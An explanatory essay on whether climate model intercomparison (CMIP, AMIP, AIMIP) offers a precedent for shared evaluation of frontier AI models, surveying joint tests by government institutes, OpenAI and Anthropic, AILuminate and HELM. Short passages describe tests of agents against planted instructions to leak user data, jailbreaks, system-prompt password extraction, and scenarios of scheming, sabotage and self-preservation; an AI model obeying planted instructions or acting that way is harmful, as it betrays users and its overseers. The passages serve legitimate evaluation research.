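# Climate model intercomparison as a precedent for shared evaluation of competing AI models

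## What climate model intercomparison is, and the argument from it to AI

In a model intercomparison project (MIP), several groups run the same experiments on their own models and release the results for comparison. The largest is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in 1995 under the World Climate Research Programme, an international body that coordinates climate research. Dozens of modelling centres take part, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) draws heavily on their results in its reports. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have no shared evaluation on that scale. Each tests its own models largely in its own way, and outsiders struggle to compare the scores. CMIP is therefore a natural precedent for anyone who wants AI developers to evaluate their models together, though how far it applies depends on how the climate arrangement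 works.

### Climate models, and why there are so many

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. Modellers divide the planet into a three-dimensional grid of cells and write equations for the materials in each cell and the energy moving through it. According to *Climate Models*, an explainer from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, scientists then specify the forcing, meaning external drivers of climate such as greenhouse gases or volcanic dust. The computer solves the equations in every cell, passes the results to neighbouring cells and solves again, and each repetition moves the simulation forward by one time step. *What is a climate model?*, from Britain's National Centre for Atmospheric Science, says the code of a typical model would fill 18,000 printed pages.

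One good climate model may not be enough, because the grid cells are too large for physics to determine every line of the code. In the models described in *AMIP* (Gates 1992), the finer grids had cells of about 2.5 by 3.75 degrees of latitude and longitude and the coarser ones about 4 by 6, which is hundreds of kilometres on a side. Clouds are far smaller, so modellers have to replace them with formulas that estimate their average effect on a cell. According to CMIP's website, each model simplifies in its own way. Gates found wide variation in the treatment of radiation, convection, clouds, friction and soil, and between 2 and 30 vertical layers. Often nobody knows which choice is right. CMIP's sixth phase had more than 100 models from 49 groups, according to USDA Climate Hubs' *Who makes climate models?*

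The best argument for keeping many models is an experiment from the 1980s. Robert Cess, an atmospheric scientist at Stony Brook, wanted to know why models differed so much in climate sensitivity, the eventual warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Simulating the warming itself would have taken too much computer time, so each group shifted the sea surface temperature in its model up and down by 2°C and calculated how the planet's energy balance changed. In *Intercomparison and interpretation of climate feedback processes* (1990), Cess and colleagues reported a roughly threefold spread in one measure of sensitivity across 19 models, and traced most of it to how the models represented clouds. With only one model, they would have had no other results to compare and no reason to suspect the clouds.

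Some twenty years later, Cess told a symposium that the spread among the models had shown no sign of narrowing (summarised by Potter, Bader and colleagues in *Celebrating Two Decades of the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison*). Comparison had identified where the models disagreed but had not reduced the disagreement.

Climate scientists use the word "ensemble" for two kinds of sets of model runs. In the first, one group runs one model many times from slightly different starting states, and the spread of results shows how much the simulated climate varies by chance. In the second, many groups each run their own model, so the spread also reflects differences in how the groups built their models.

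### Before common experiments

*The WCRP CMIP3 Multimodel Dataset* (Meehl, Covey and colleagues, 2007) describes how, in the 1980s, separate groups developed, ran and analysed their own models, and outsiders had little access to the data. Primitive networks, scarce storage and temperament all limited sharing. At the symposium that Potter and colleagues describe, the Canadian modeller George Boer remembered colleagues as often fiercely protective of their results, and Lennart Bengtsson, a former director of the European weather centre, remembered comparisons as exchanges of maps and diagrams.

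Comparing the models properly required common inputs as well as better access. Suppose one group's model warms by 2°C and another's by 4°C, but the second group also assumed a brighter Sun. The two-degree gap then reflects differences in both the models and their inputs, and later analysis cannot cleanly separate them. If both models are given the same inputs, any remaining difference comes from the models, apart from chance variation. Gates formally distinguished "level 1" intercomparisons, in which analysts collect results from uncoordinated and possibly disparate runs, from "level 2" intercomparisons, in which the groups make their runs for the purpose of being compared. He considered the move to a standardised simulation a major step, though it sounds simple.

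When climate modelling groups worked without coordination, large disagreements between their models could go unnoticed. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, a history of the project by Durack, Taylor and colleagues, reports that when specialists in the 1980s compared one component, the code that calculates radiation, the results for infrared radiation under cloudless skies differed by 30 to 70 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air changes the planet's energy balance by only about 4 watts per square metre.

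### From AMIP to CMIP7

In 1989 W. Lawrence Gates took a plan for systematically comparing climate models to the US Department of Energy. The department agreed to fund it at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which already had the computers and a group of atmospheric scientists. The plan became the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison (PCMDI), whose first large undertaking was the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP).

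AMIP asked every group to simulate the same decade, 1979 to 1988. PCMDI supplied observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice for each of the 120 months, and all groups used the same carbon dioxide concentration (345 parts per million) and strength of sunlight. Gates standardised little else. Each group kept its own land surface, mountain heights and starting conditions, and returned an agreed list of monthly averages. PCMDI also offered computer time at Livermore. According to Durack and colleagues, AMIP gave many groups their first chance to run their model for longer than one simulated year. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut, 2020) records that 31 groups, almost the whole field, had taken part by 1995. The data were not yet open, so when somebody proposed a study, the organisers polled the groups on whether they would release their output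 for it.

AMIP could not simulate climate change because it prescribed the ocean. That required coupled models, in which atmosphere and ocean affect each other, and CMIP began in late 1995 to compare them. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* (Meehl, Boer and colleagues, 2000) lists 21 models in the first phase, virtually every global coupled model then in existence. In that phase, the models simulated climate under constant conditions. In the second, 17 of them simulated it with carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year, which doubles it in about 70 years.

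CMIP3 arose from a problem with the IPCC's third report, for which modelling groups received some 30 emission scenarios so late that only a few groups managed to run two. The organisers resolved to start earlier for the next report, and from 2003 they planned twelve experiments, including three scenarios for the twenty-first century. The output was too large for the networks of the day, so groups received hard disks, copied their data onto them and posted them to Livermore. The bigger change was that PCMDI, with the groups' consent, offered the data free for non-commercial purposes to anyone who registered and accepted the terms. Potter and colleagues count more than 1,200 scientists who received the data and more than 300 journal articles that followed.

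The organisers then skipped a number so that CMIP5 would match the IPCC's fifth report. The table compares AMIP with the three phases since CMIP opened its data. Durack and colleagues give the counts of experiments and variables, and the number of groups for CMIP5 and CMIP6. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues give the number of groups for AMIP, and Meehl and colleagues give it for CMIP3.

| Project | Planning began | Experiments | Groups | Requested variables |
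|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP | 1989 | 1 | 31 | 32 |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 12 | 17 | 143 |
| CMIP5 | 2008 | 37 | 26 | 986 |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 322 | 49 | 2,062 |

A typical group ran fewer than the 322 experiments in CMIP6, which required only a small set of baseline experiments called the DECK and made the rest optional. Demand was also concentrated, with 16 experiments accounting for about nine in ten recorded downloads. The number of groups is approximate, since CMIP's website gives it as "more than 50" for the sixth phase.

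CMIP7 is now under way. In *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (May 2026), Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues expected more than 30 centres to contribute, so it is not yet clear whether participation will match that of CMIP6.

### CMIP and the IPCC are separate bodies

People often use the names CMIP and IPCC interchangeably, which Durack and colleagues object to. The IPCC is a United Nations panel that assesses published research, and it does not run CMIP. CMIP is a research project in which modelling groups and other scientists agree on experiments and publish papers on the results. The IPCC's authors then judge the value of those papers.

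CMIP and the IPCC still rely on each other. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues found that four of the seven figures in the policymakers' summary of the IPCC's fourth report came from CMIP results. The prospect of appearing in an IPCC report, in turn, helped to motivate modelling groups and set the timetable of CMIP's later phases. Durack and colleagues write that the IPCC's assessments would have been impossible without CMIP. This is too strong for the first report, which appeared in 1990, before CMIP existed, and used much simpler models for its scenarios, but it is more plausible for the reports since 2007.

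### Frontier models and benchmarks

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. It can answer questions, write computer code and operate other software. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Nobody can tell what a new model can do from how it was trained, so developers test it. They usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark might consist of several hundred programming problems, each with a small program that checks whether the solution works.

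Two developers can publish scores on the same benchmark and still have run different experiments. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and other settings that testers use to draw out what a model can do. The number of attempts alone can affect scores more than a real difference between models does. A model with an even chance of solving each problem on any one try will score about 50% with a single attempt. If the tester allows three independent attempts and gives credit for any success, the same model's expected score is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Developers may also use different versions or subsets of the questions, or grade the answers differently. A model's training data may include some of the answers, a problem known as contamination. Developers usually publish only a percentage, without the transcripts (the full records of inputs, outputs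 and tool use) that would let an outsider check it.

In Gates's terms, a chart that puts one company's published score next to a rival's is a level 1 comparison. The proposal to learn from CMIP is essentially to move to level 2.

Despite its name, the AI Model Intercomparison Project covers weather and climate models that use machine learning, not AI models in general. PCMDI's *AIMIP* explains that the project is led mainly by the Allen Institute for AI and benchmarks models from groups such as NVIDIA, Google Research and universities. The project shows that climate model intercomparison can include a new kind of climate model, but not what would happen if the same format were applied to general-purpose AI systems that their makers sell.

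### The argument from precedent

Put as premises, the case for carrying CMIP over to AI looks like this:

1. Rivals will take part voluntarily. Modelling centres join CMIP by choice, and frontier AI developers would join a similar exercise by choice.
2. Organisers can define a common experiment, with the same tasks, tools and budget for systems that different companies have built differently.
3. Outputs suffice for comparison. Outsiders can learn what they need from what a model produces while the model itself stays private.
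4. Scores resist gaming. A participant cannot raise its score much without improving the ability or behaviour that the score is supposed to measure.
5. Several models tell us more than one, both where their results agree and where they diverge.
6. The work and the pace are bearable. Staff can run the experiments alongside their main job and finish while the results still matter.
7. Somebody can pay for the infrastructure, including the archive, the software and the people who maintain them.
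8. Assessors will use the results, as the IPCC's authors use CMIP's.

Therefore frontier AI developers could run a shared evaluation on CMIP's pattern, and it would be worth the trouble.

Some of these premises matter more than others. The exercise can't happen without both volunteers and a common experiment. If scores are easy to game, the exercise could still go ahead but do harm, because a misleading score from a shared protocol has more authority than one a company announces itself. If the models are near copies of one another, readers can't draw conclusions from their agreement but can still compare them individually.

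The record of climate model intercomparison supports most of the premises for climate, with qualifications. Groups that volunteered for AMIP were offered free computer time. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, concede that the burden still falls mostly on the modelling centres, while the scientific credit goes to those who analyse the output. This record alone cannot show that the premises hold for AI. Climate models all simulate the same planet, whose past has been measured, and the decade AMIP used had already happened when the groups simulated it. AI models have no such shared target, so somebody has to choose the tasks and decide what counts as doing well. This makes the premises about the common experiment and about gaming much harder to support.

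Some researchers dispute even the climate half of the argument. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues argue that CMIP, by making its output so easy to obtain, drew research towards one kind of model and away from simpler ones. They also see a growing gap between the people who build the models and the people who use the results and treat the models as black boxes. If they are right, a shared evaluation could narrow AI research even if all eight premises are true of AI.

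## Joint evaluations of frontier AI that already exist

Governments, companies and universities already run exercises that they describe as joint or shared evaluations of AI. Whether any of them is a counterpart to CMIP depends on which parts of CMIP matter, and five seem essential:

1. A common protocol: written rules that fix the inputs, the settings and the reporting before anybody runs the experiment.
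2. Participation by the developers: the people who build each model run the experiment on it, knowing that their results will appear beside their rivals'.
3. A common results format: every group writes its output in the same way, so that one program can read all of it.
4. A public archive: anyone can download the output itself as well as a summary of it. For an AI model, the output is the transcript.
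5. Analysis by outsiders: people who neither built the models nor ran the experiments publish findings from the archive.

An exercise can have some of these features without the others. AMIP had a protocol and volunteers more than a decade before CMIP3 opened its data to the public, so an AI exercise without a public archive may just be at an early stage.

Three other kinds of evaluation look similar. A leaderboard ranks models by score. Its operator usually runs the tests or collects the numbers, and the developers need not agree to anything. An audit examines one company closely, often using confidential information. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks all frontier AI developers to admit auditors of this kind. The auditors would keep editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings,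 and examine a company's training and oversight practices as well as its models. That goes much deeper than CMIP, which does not inspect the code of participating models. But auditors who use different methods can produce findings that readers cannot compare, and the letter does not ask for common methods. It asks companies to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree. The third kind is a one-off government test, in which an agency examines a single model for its own purposes and decides what to publish.

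### Institutes that compare their methods

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together public AI testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It announced its current name in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025).

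The network has run three joint tests. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, dates the first two to November 2024 and February 2025. The first was a trial on one openly released model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

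The third exercise was the largest, and its results came out in July 2025. Eight countries and the European Commission took part, but the United States did not. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants tested agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with software tools. Half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of private information, and the other half covered hacking.

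For the first half, the participants took tasks mostly from public benchmarks and translated them from English into eight other languages, which gave 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks openly asked for help with a crime. Others were innocent requests that could expose the agent to a malicious instruction, such as a file containing an instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. A third group was risky because the requests were ambiguous, such as a request to send information to somebody when two contacts had the same name. Singapore ran two models on every task in every language, using simulated tools, and human annotators marked each transcript pass or fail.

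Model A, a large proprietary model, passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language. Model B, a smaller model that anyone can download, passed 14% to 35%. The highest pass rates in the previous exercise, which used conversations, were about 99%. Seah and colleagues warn that the two exercises used different models and topics, so the drop is at best a sign that agents are harder to make safe.

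The pass rates also mix safety with competence. On the vague requests, an agent failed if it leaked data or if it could not work its tools. Such tool failures occurred in about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Incompetence could also make a model look safer. Model B resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team, which handled Farsi, suspected that the model was worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

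The exercise also tested whether AI models could grade the results. One AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient. This is a serious problem for an evaluation on CMIP's scale, since people cannot read millions of transcripts.

In the hacking half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, E and F, on 119 exercises in which an agent must break into something to find a hidden piece of text. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per exercise and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Each institute then varied different settings, much as CMIP6 combined a compulsory set of experiments, the DECK, with optional ones.

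The choice of benchmark affected success far more than any setting did. Rewording the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference, and doubling the token budget produced almost no extra successes. The finding about budgets may not hold for newer models. In 2026, UK AISI reported that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes its measured capability and the apparent pace of frontier progress. A protocol with a fixed budget might suit one generation of models but understate the capabilities of the next.

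Many failures came largely from faults in the tests rather than from the models, which the institutes discovered by searching and reading the transcripts. One task's instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and four out of ten attempts failed because of it. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. A capable enough agent could have worked around many of these faults, but a difference that large could distort a comparison between the two models.

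The report also has a few inconsistencies that outsiders could resolve if they had the data. Its statistical analysis found that Model E did worse at higher temperature settings, which make a model's output more random, and that Model F did not, but the list of key findings swaps the two models. The analysis is probably right, since it matches a separate chapter on temperature, but readers cannot rerun the test to check because Seah and colleagues withhold the models' names. The Canadian appendix gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1%, and the French appendix gives 60%. The two teams may have treated unassessable runs differently, which a common results format would prevent.

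These gaps matter less given the purpose of the exercise. Seah and colleagues write that the institutes wanted to learn how to test agents, and that the results and the models' capabilities were not the main point. CMIP compares models on a fixed experiment, whereas the institutes compared ways of testing a few models, which is closer to sending the same blood sample to several laboratories. A serious shared evaluation would need that work first. But no company took part as a developer, and a company whose model is identified only as "Model A" gets no credit for good results and no embarrassment from bad ones.

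Since then the network seems to have focused on written guidance. In December 2025 its members met industry representatives in San Diego, where a preliminary consensus on automated evaluation emerged, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it advises evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, elicitation and keeping logs. The network plans to give agents particular attention in its next round of guidance.

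Joint testing has continued on a smaller scale. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how the institute and its Korean counterpart tested whether agents can finish ordinary multi-step tasks, such as customer service, without leaking sensitive data.

### Two developers test each other

The clearest case of a joint evaluation by frontier developers took place in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its models' usual external safeguards so that the tests could run.

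In one test, OpenAI hid a password in a model's instructions and then tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini on tests of jailbreaking, meaning attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. On tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Letting a model reason before answering did not always help, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning.

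The other half of the exercise is listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. It placed models in simulated scenarios involving misuse, flattery of the user, sabotage and self-preservation, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). No model seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse.

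OpenAI warned, with good reason, against reading these results as a ranking. In one test, for example, people had developed attacks in long conversations with particular OpenAI models, and the testers replayed those conversations to Claude. The Claude models did very well, but an attack developed against one model may miss the weak points of another, so the test probably favoured Claude. OpenAI also left out a class of tests because the two companies structure their models' instructions differently.

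Another difficulty, shown by the results on false answers, is that which model is better depends on the scoring rule. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. Suppose one model declines 70 questions out of 100 and gets 12 of the other 30 right, while a second model declines 10 and gets 40 of the other 90 right. The second model ranks higher if the rule counts correct answers (40 against 12), but the first ranks higher if it counts errors (18 against 50). Both rules are reasonable, so a common protocol would have to choose one, or report both, and this would have to be decided before the companies saw their results.

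Each half of the exercise had a protocol of sorts, written by one of the rivals alone. Readers got scores and selected examples, but not a full set of transcripts. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which was already replacing the OpenAI models tested. Still, the exercise is evidence that rivals will sometimes volunteer for joint evaluation. OpenAI found the evaluations fairly easy to run and thought that more standardisation would make later rounds even easier.

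A second round does not seem to have followed. Anthropic has since released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to build test scenarios for other models. It gives outsiders a common instrument, though they still have to agree on how to use it.

### Secret prompts and government tests

AILuminate has more of a common protocol. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, launched this safety benchmark for chat systems in December 2024. It covers twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime and self-harm, with 24,000 prompts. Half are for practice, and half stay secret for official grading. AI judges decide which responses break the rules, and each system receives one of five grades. The top grade requires that fewer than one response in a thousand break the rules, and no system earned it in the first results. The middle grade means that a system does roughly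 as well as a reference point built from small open models.

Unlike most benchmarks, AILuminate has rules that developers helped to write. Keeping the test material secret makes it harder for a company to train on the questions, but it also keeps outsiders from reading the responses behind a grade. Without those responses, an outsider can't tell whether a system graded "Good" had a few severe failures or many trivial ones.

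Governments have had closer access to individual models. According to UK AISI, it and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The reports came out in November and December 2024. The UK institute tests models before and after release, and its findings help companies strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. That purpose explains some of the secrecy, because an agency that finds a way around a model's defences should tell the company first, and publishing the transcript would give attackers the method.

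A series of such tests can be used to compare models. UK AISI has run successive models through a set of multi-step simulated cyberattacks, and in 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one from start to finish. In July 2026 the British and American institutes compared Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with rival models on the same tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that leading American models achieved full exploits, which give an attacker complete control of the target program, on 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, another open Chinese model, achieved none.

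This is the most informative comparison of hacking ability among the cases here, and two governments back it. But the developers did not agree on the protocol among themselves, and outsiders have to trust the institutes' account of the runs. A voluntary American scheme from August 2026 goes further towards regular testing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House settled the framework weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The scheme covers only hacking, so even if every developer took part, most of what people want to know about a model would remain untested.

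### Comparisons made without the developers

A university can evaluate many models by itself. In 2022 researchers at Stanford published HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, which tested 30 models on 42 kinds of task with standardised prompts. They measured seven things, including accuracy, bias and how well a model's confidence matched its success rate. Before then, the average model had results on about 18% of the core tasks, so two models often had few scores in common. HELM raised the figure to 96%. The researchers also published the prompts and the models' responses, so anyone could recalculate the scores or look for patterns they had missed.

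HELM has almost everything that makes CMIP useful to outsiders, but model developers supplied access at most. This kept them from choosing flattering settings, but it also meant that the people who knew each model best had no part in eliciting its abilities. A company whose model scored badly could say, perhaps correctly, that the testers had used it wrongly. A modelling centre in CMIP cannot easily make that complaint, because its own staff ran the model.

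The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, starts from benchmark scores instead of model runs. No single benchmark covers all models, because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones are too hard for older models. The index therefore uses a statistical model to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability together. If models A and B have both taken one test, and B and C have both taken another, B's results link the two tests, so the index can place A and C on one scale even though they have no test in common.

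This works well for following progress over several years. But the scores come from various sources, including the developers, and the method cannot remove differences in elicitation already present in them. In Gates's terms it is a sophisticated level 1 comparison. Readers also cannot learn from its single number why two models differ, whereas Cess's experiment on clouds could show this for climate models.

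### Promises made in 2026

In November 2026 governments and AI companies promised something closer to CMIP. The Paris Call, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits its signers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The signers, who include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared repository that the public can use.

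The repository "could encompass" testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests, but the declaration requires none of these. Sharing findings is also different from sharing model output. If CMIP's archive held only each modelling centre's conclusions, nobody could have used it to discover something the centres had overlooked. The declaration sets no date for the repository and names no organisation to run it. Developers promise to support independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

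Even the list of signers is uncertain. The Dutch government names nine governments and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and adding the Japanese firm Sakana AI. It is clear, however, that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A shared evaluation without Google would omit one of the three developers with the strongest public models.

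Google does belong to another plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it would be modeled on FINRA, through which American securities brokers write rules for themselves and check that members follow them. Such a body would resemble a standing auditor more than CMIP, though it could adopt a common protocol if its members wanted one. The three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023 and which publishes guidance on safety testing. That guidance is useful groundwork, but companies that follow it are still far from running the same experiment.

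It is unclear how much of a joint evaluation the public could ever see, whoever runs it. In an essay that UK AISI summarises, Canada's AI safety institute has argued for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's aims and methods, but for withholding test sets on weapons or hacking and details of successful attacks on safeguards. A transcript of a model explaining how to make a nerve agent should stay private, but most existing exercises also don't release transcripts that would be harmless to publish, such as one of a model failing to book a flight.

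### How the cases compare

"Access only" in the table means a developer let others use its model but did not run the test itself. The CMIP row describes the project since CMIP3, and the last row lists promises.

| Case | Common protocol | Developers take part | Common results format | Public archive | Outside analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Institutes' third joint test | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
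| OpenAI and Anthropic | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| AILuminate | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Government tests before release | Partly | Access only | No | No | No |
| HELM | Yes | Access only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No | No | Yes | Scores only | Yes |
| Paris Call | Promised | Promised | Promised | Promised | Unclear |

Four of the six existing efforts have neither a public archive nor the outside analysis that depends on one, and these are the features most often missing. Full participation by developers is also rare, and no effort has yet combined it with an open archive. OpenAI and Anthropic took part in their own exercise but kept most of the transcripts private. Stanford published HELM's transcripts, but it ran the models itself.

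## Running the same experiment on different models

The hard part of designing a common experiment is deciding how much to standardise. The protocol has to fix enough that differences in set-up don't spoil the comparison, but not so much that some models can't take part, or can do so only in a form their makers would never use. CMIP fixes the forcings, the length of each run and the list of outputs, and lets each modelling centre build its model as it likes.

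### The DECK and its forcings

DECK is short for Diagnostics, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima (German for "climate"). The table lists its experiments as Dunne and colleagues define them for CMIP7.

| Experiment | What the centre simulates | Length | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| amip | The atmosphere alone, over observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice | 1979 to 2021 | Comparison with observations |
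| piControl | The whole climate under constant conditions of 1850 | 400 years or more | Drift and natural variability |
| 1pctCO2 | Carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year | 150 years | Warming while carbon dioxide is still rising |
| abrupt-4xCO2 | Carbon dioxide at four times its 1850 level from the first day | 300 years recommended | Climate sensitivity |
| historical | The recent past, with all forcings changing | 1850 to 2021 | Comparison with observations, baseline for scenarios |
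| piClim (three runs) | The atmosphere alone, over the model's own pre-industrial sea surface | 30 years each | The strength of a forcing in that model |

The other coupled runs depend on the control run. A climate model can drift, meaning its temperature slowly rises or falls without any outside cause. Centres therefore start the carbon dioxide experiments at least 100 years into the control run, and analysts subtract the control from the results, which leaves the effect of the carbon dioxide plus some chance variation.

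CMIP7 added the historical run to the DECK, made the piClim runs compulsory and increased the recommended length of the run with quadrupled carbon dioxide from 150 to 300 years. For the amip and historical runs, modelling centres use the same ten forcing datasets. They include data on sunlight, volcanic eruptions, land use, fires and the concentrations of 43 greenhouse and ozone-depleting gases.

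Centres still tune their own models beforehand, choose how to bring them to a steady state and repeat a run as many times as their resources allow. The same amount of carbon dioxide also disturbs the energy balance more in some models than in others. CMIP uses the piClim runs to measure this difference rather than remove it, so that analysts can separate the size of the disturbance from the strength of the model's response.

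CMIP7 also encourages centres to supply their models with emissions of carbon dioxide as an alternative to concentrations. Every model can receive the same input in either experiment, but only the one with emissions lets differences in how the models' forests and oceans absorb carbon affect the results. In CMIP6, the carbon dioxide concentrations for 2014 in the models driven by emissions ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high.

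### Climate sensitivity from a single run

The quadrupling run is an example of an artificial experiment that can measure the same property in every model. When a centre suddenly quadruples the carbon dioxide in its model, the simulated planet takes in more energy than it gives off, so it warms. As it warms, it gives off more energy to space, until the imbalance reaches zero and the warming stops. With a full ocean this takes thousands of simulated years, which is too much computation to do for every model.

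Gregory, Ingram and colleagues (2004), in *A new method for diagnosing radiative forcing and climate sensitivity*, found a short cut. They described the run with one equation:

N = F − aT

N is the energy imbalance in watts per square metre, and T is the warming so far. F is the initial imbalance the carbon dioxide causes, and a is the extra energy the planet sheds per degree of warming. If analysts plot N against T for each year of the run, the points should lie near a straight line that starts at height F and falls by a for each degree of warming.

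Suppose the fitted line gives F = 7.4 and a = 1.2. After 2 degrees of warming the imbalance is 7.4 − 2.4 = 5.0, and after 4 degrees it is 2.6. It reaches zero at T = F/a, or about 6.2 degrees. Quadrupling is two doublings, and each doubling has roughly the same effect, so the climate sensitivity is half of this, F/(2a), or about 3.1 degrees. A second model with the same F but a = 0.8 would have a sensitivity of about 4.6 degrees. Gregory and colleagues obtained numbers similar to the first set from 90 years of simulation with HadCM3, a British model, which gave F = 7.5, a = 1.19 and a sensitivity of 3.1 degrees.

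The straight line is only an approximation. In a longer run of HadCM3, the line bent, and after more than 1,000 years the estimate had risen to 4.1 degrees. Short runs still allow a fair comparison between models, but they can understate how much each would eventually warm.

Analysts also have to agree on how to calculate results from the runs. *Standardising the “Gregory method” for calculating equilibrium climate sensitivity* (Zehrung, King and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 ways of processing the same runs from 44 CMIP6 models. The choice of method hardly changed the overall range of sensitivities, but it did change the estimates for individual models. Approximating the areas of the grid cells could lower a model's estimated sensitivity by 11%, and using a different method to fit the regression line could lower it by as much as 24%.

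### AIMIP, a common experiment for AI climate models

In the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP), groups agreed to run their AI models under one protocol. The models simulate only the atmosphere and are not general-purpose AI models, but the groups built them so differently that a common experiment was not easy to define.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) covers eight models from six groups: the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA, Google Research, the University of Maryland, the ArchesWeather group, and the University of Washington working with NVIDIA. The groups could train their models only on the years 1979 to 2014 of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a conventional weather model. The models then simulated 1979 to 2024 from the same monthly sea surface temperatures and sea ice, so the last ten years were meant to be outside their training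 data. Each group made five simulations and returned them in a CMIP-compatible format, and anyone can download the results. The groups could choose how to design their models, how to treat land and how to make the five simulations differ.

One rule banned carbon dioxide concentration as an input. The concentration rises so steadily that a neural network can use it to infer the date and memorise when particular events happened, such as a major El Niño.

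Most of the AI models reproduced ERA5's average climate better than GFDL-CM4, a conventional model, did. The best had half GFDL-CM4's error in fields such as near-surface air temperature (Henn 2026, *Introducing AIMIP*). The AI models had an advantage, though, because they had trained on ERA5 and GFDL-CM4 had not been tuned to it.

The models were worse at reproducing change over time, and most underestimated the warming trend to some degree, even in the years they were trained on. After 2014, the Google, ArchesWeather and Washington models followed the faster warming fairly well, while those from the Allen Institute, Maryland and NVIDIA warmed too slowly.

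The groups also ran their models with the sea surface 2 degrees warmer everywhere, and then 4 degrees warmer. In conventional models the land then warms more than the sea, as it did in Google's higher-resolution model and the Washington model. The two ArchesWeather models warmed without the extra warming over land, and the Allen Institute, Maryland and NVIDIA models implausibly cooled over land.

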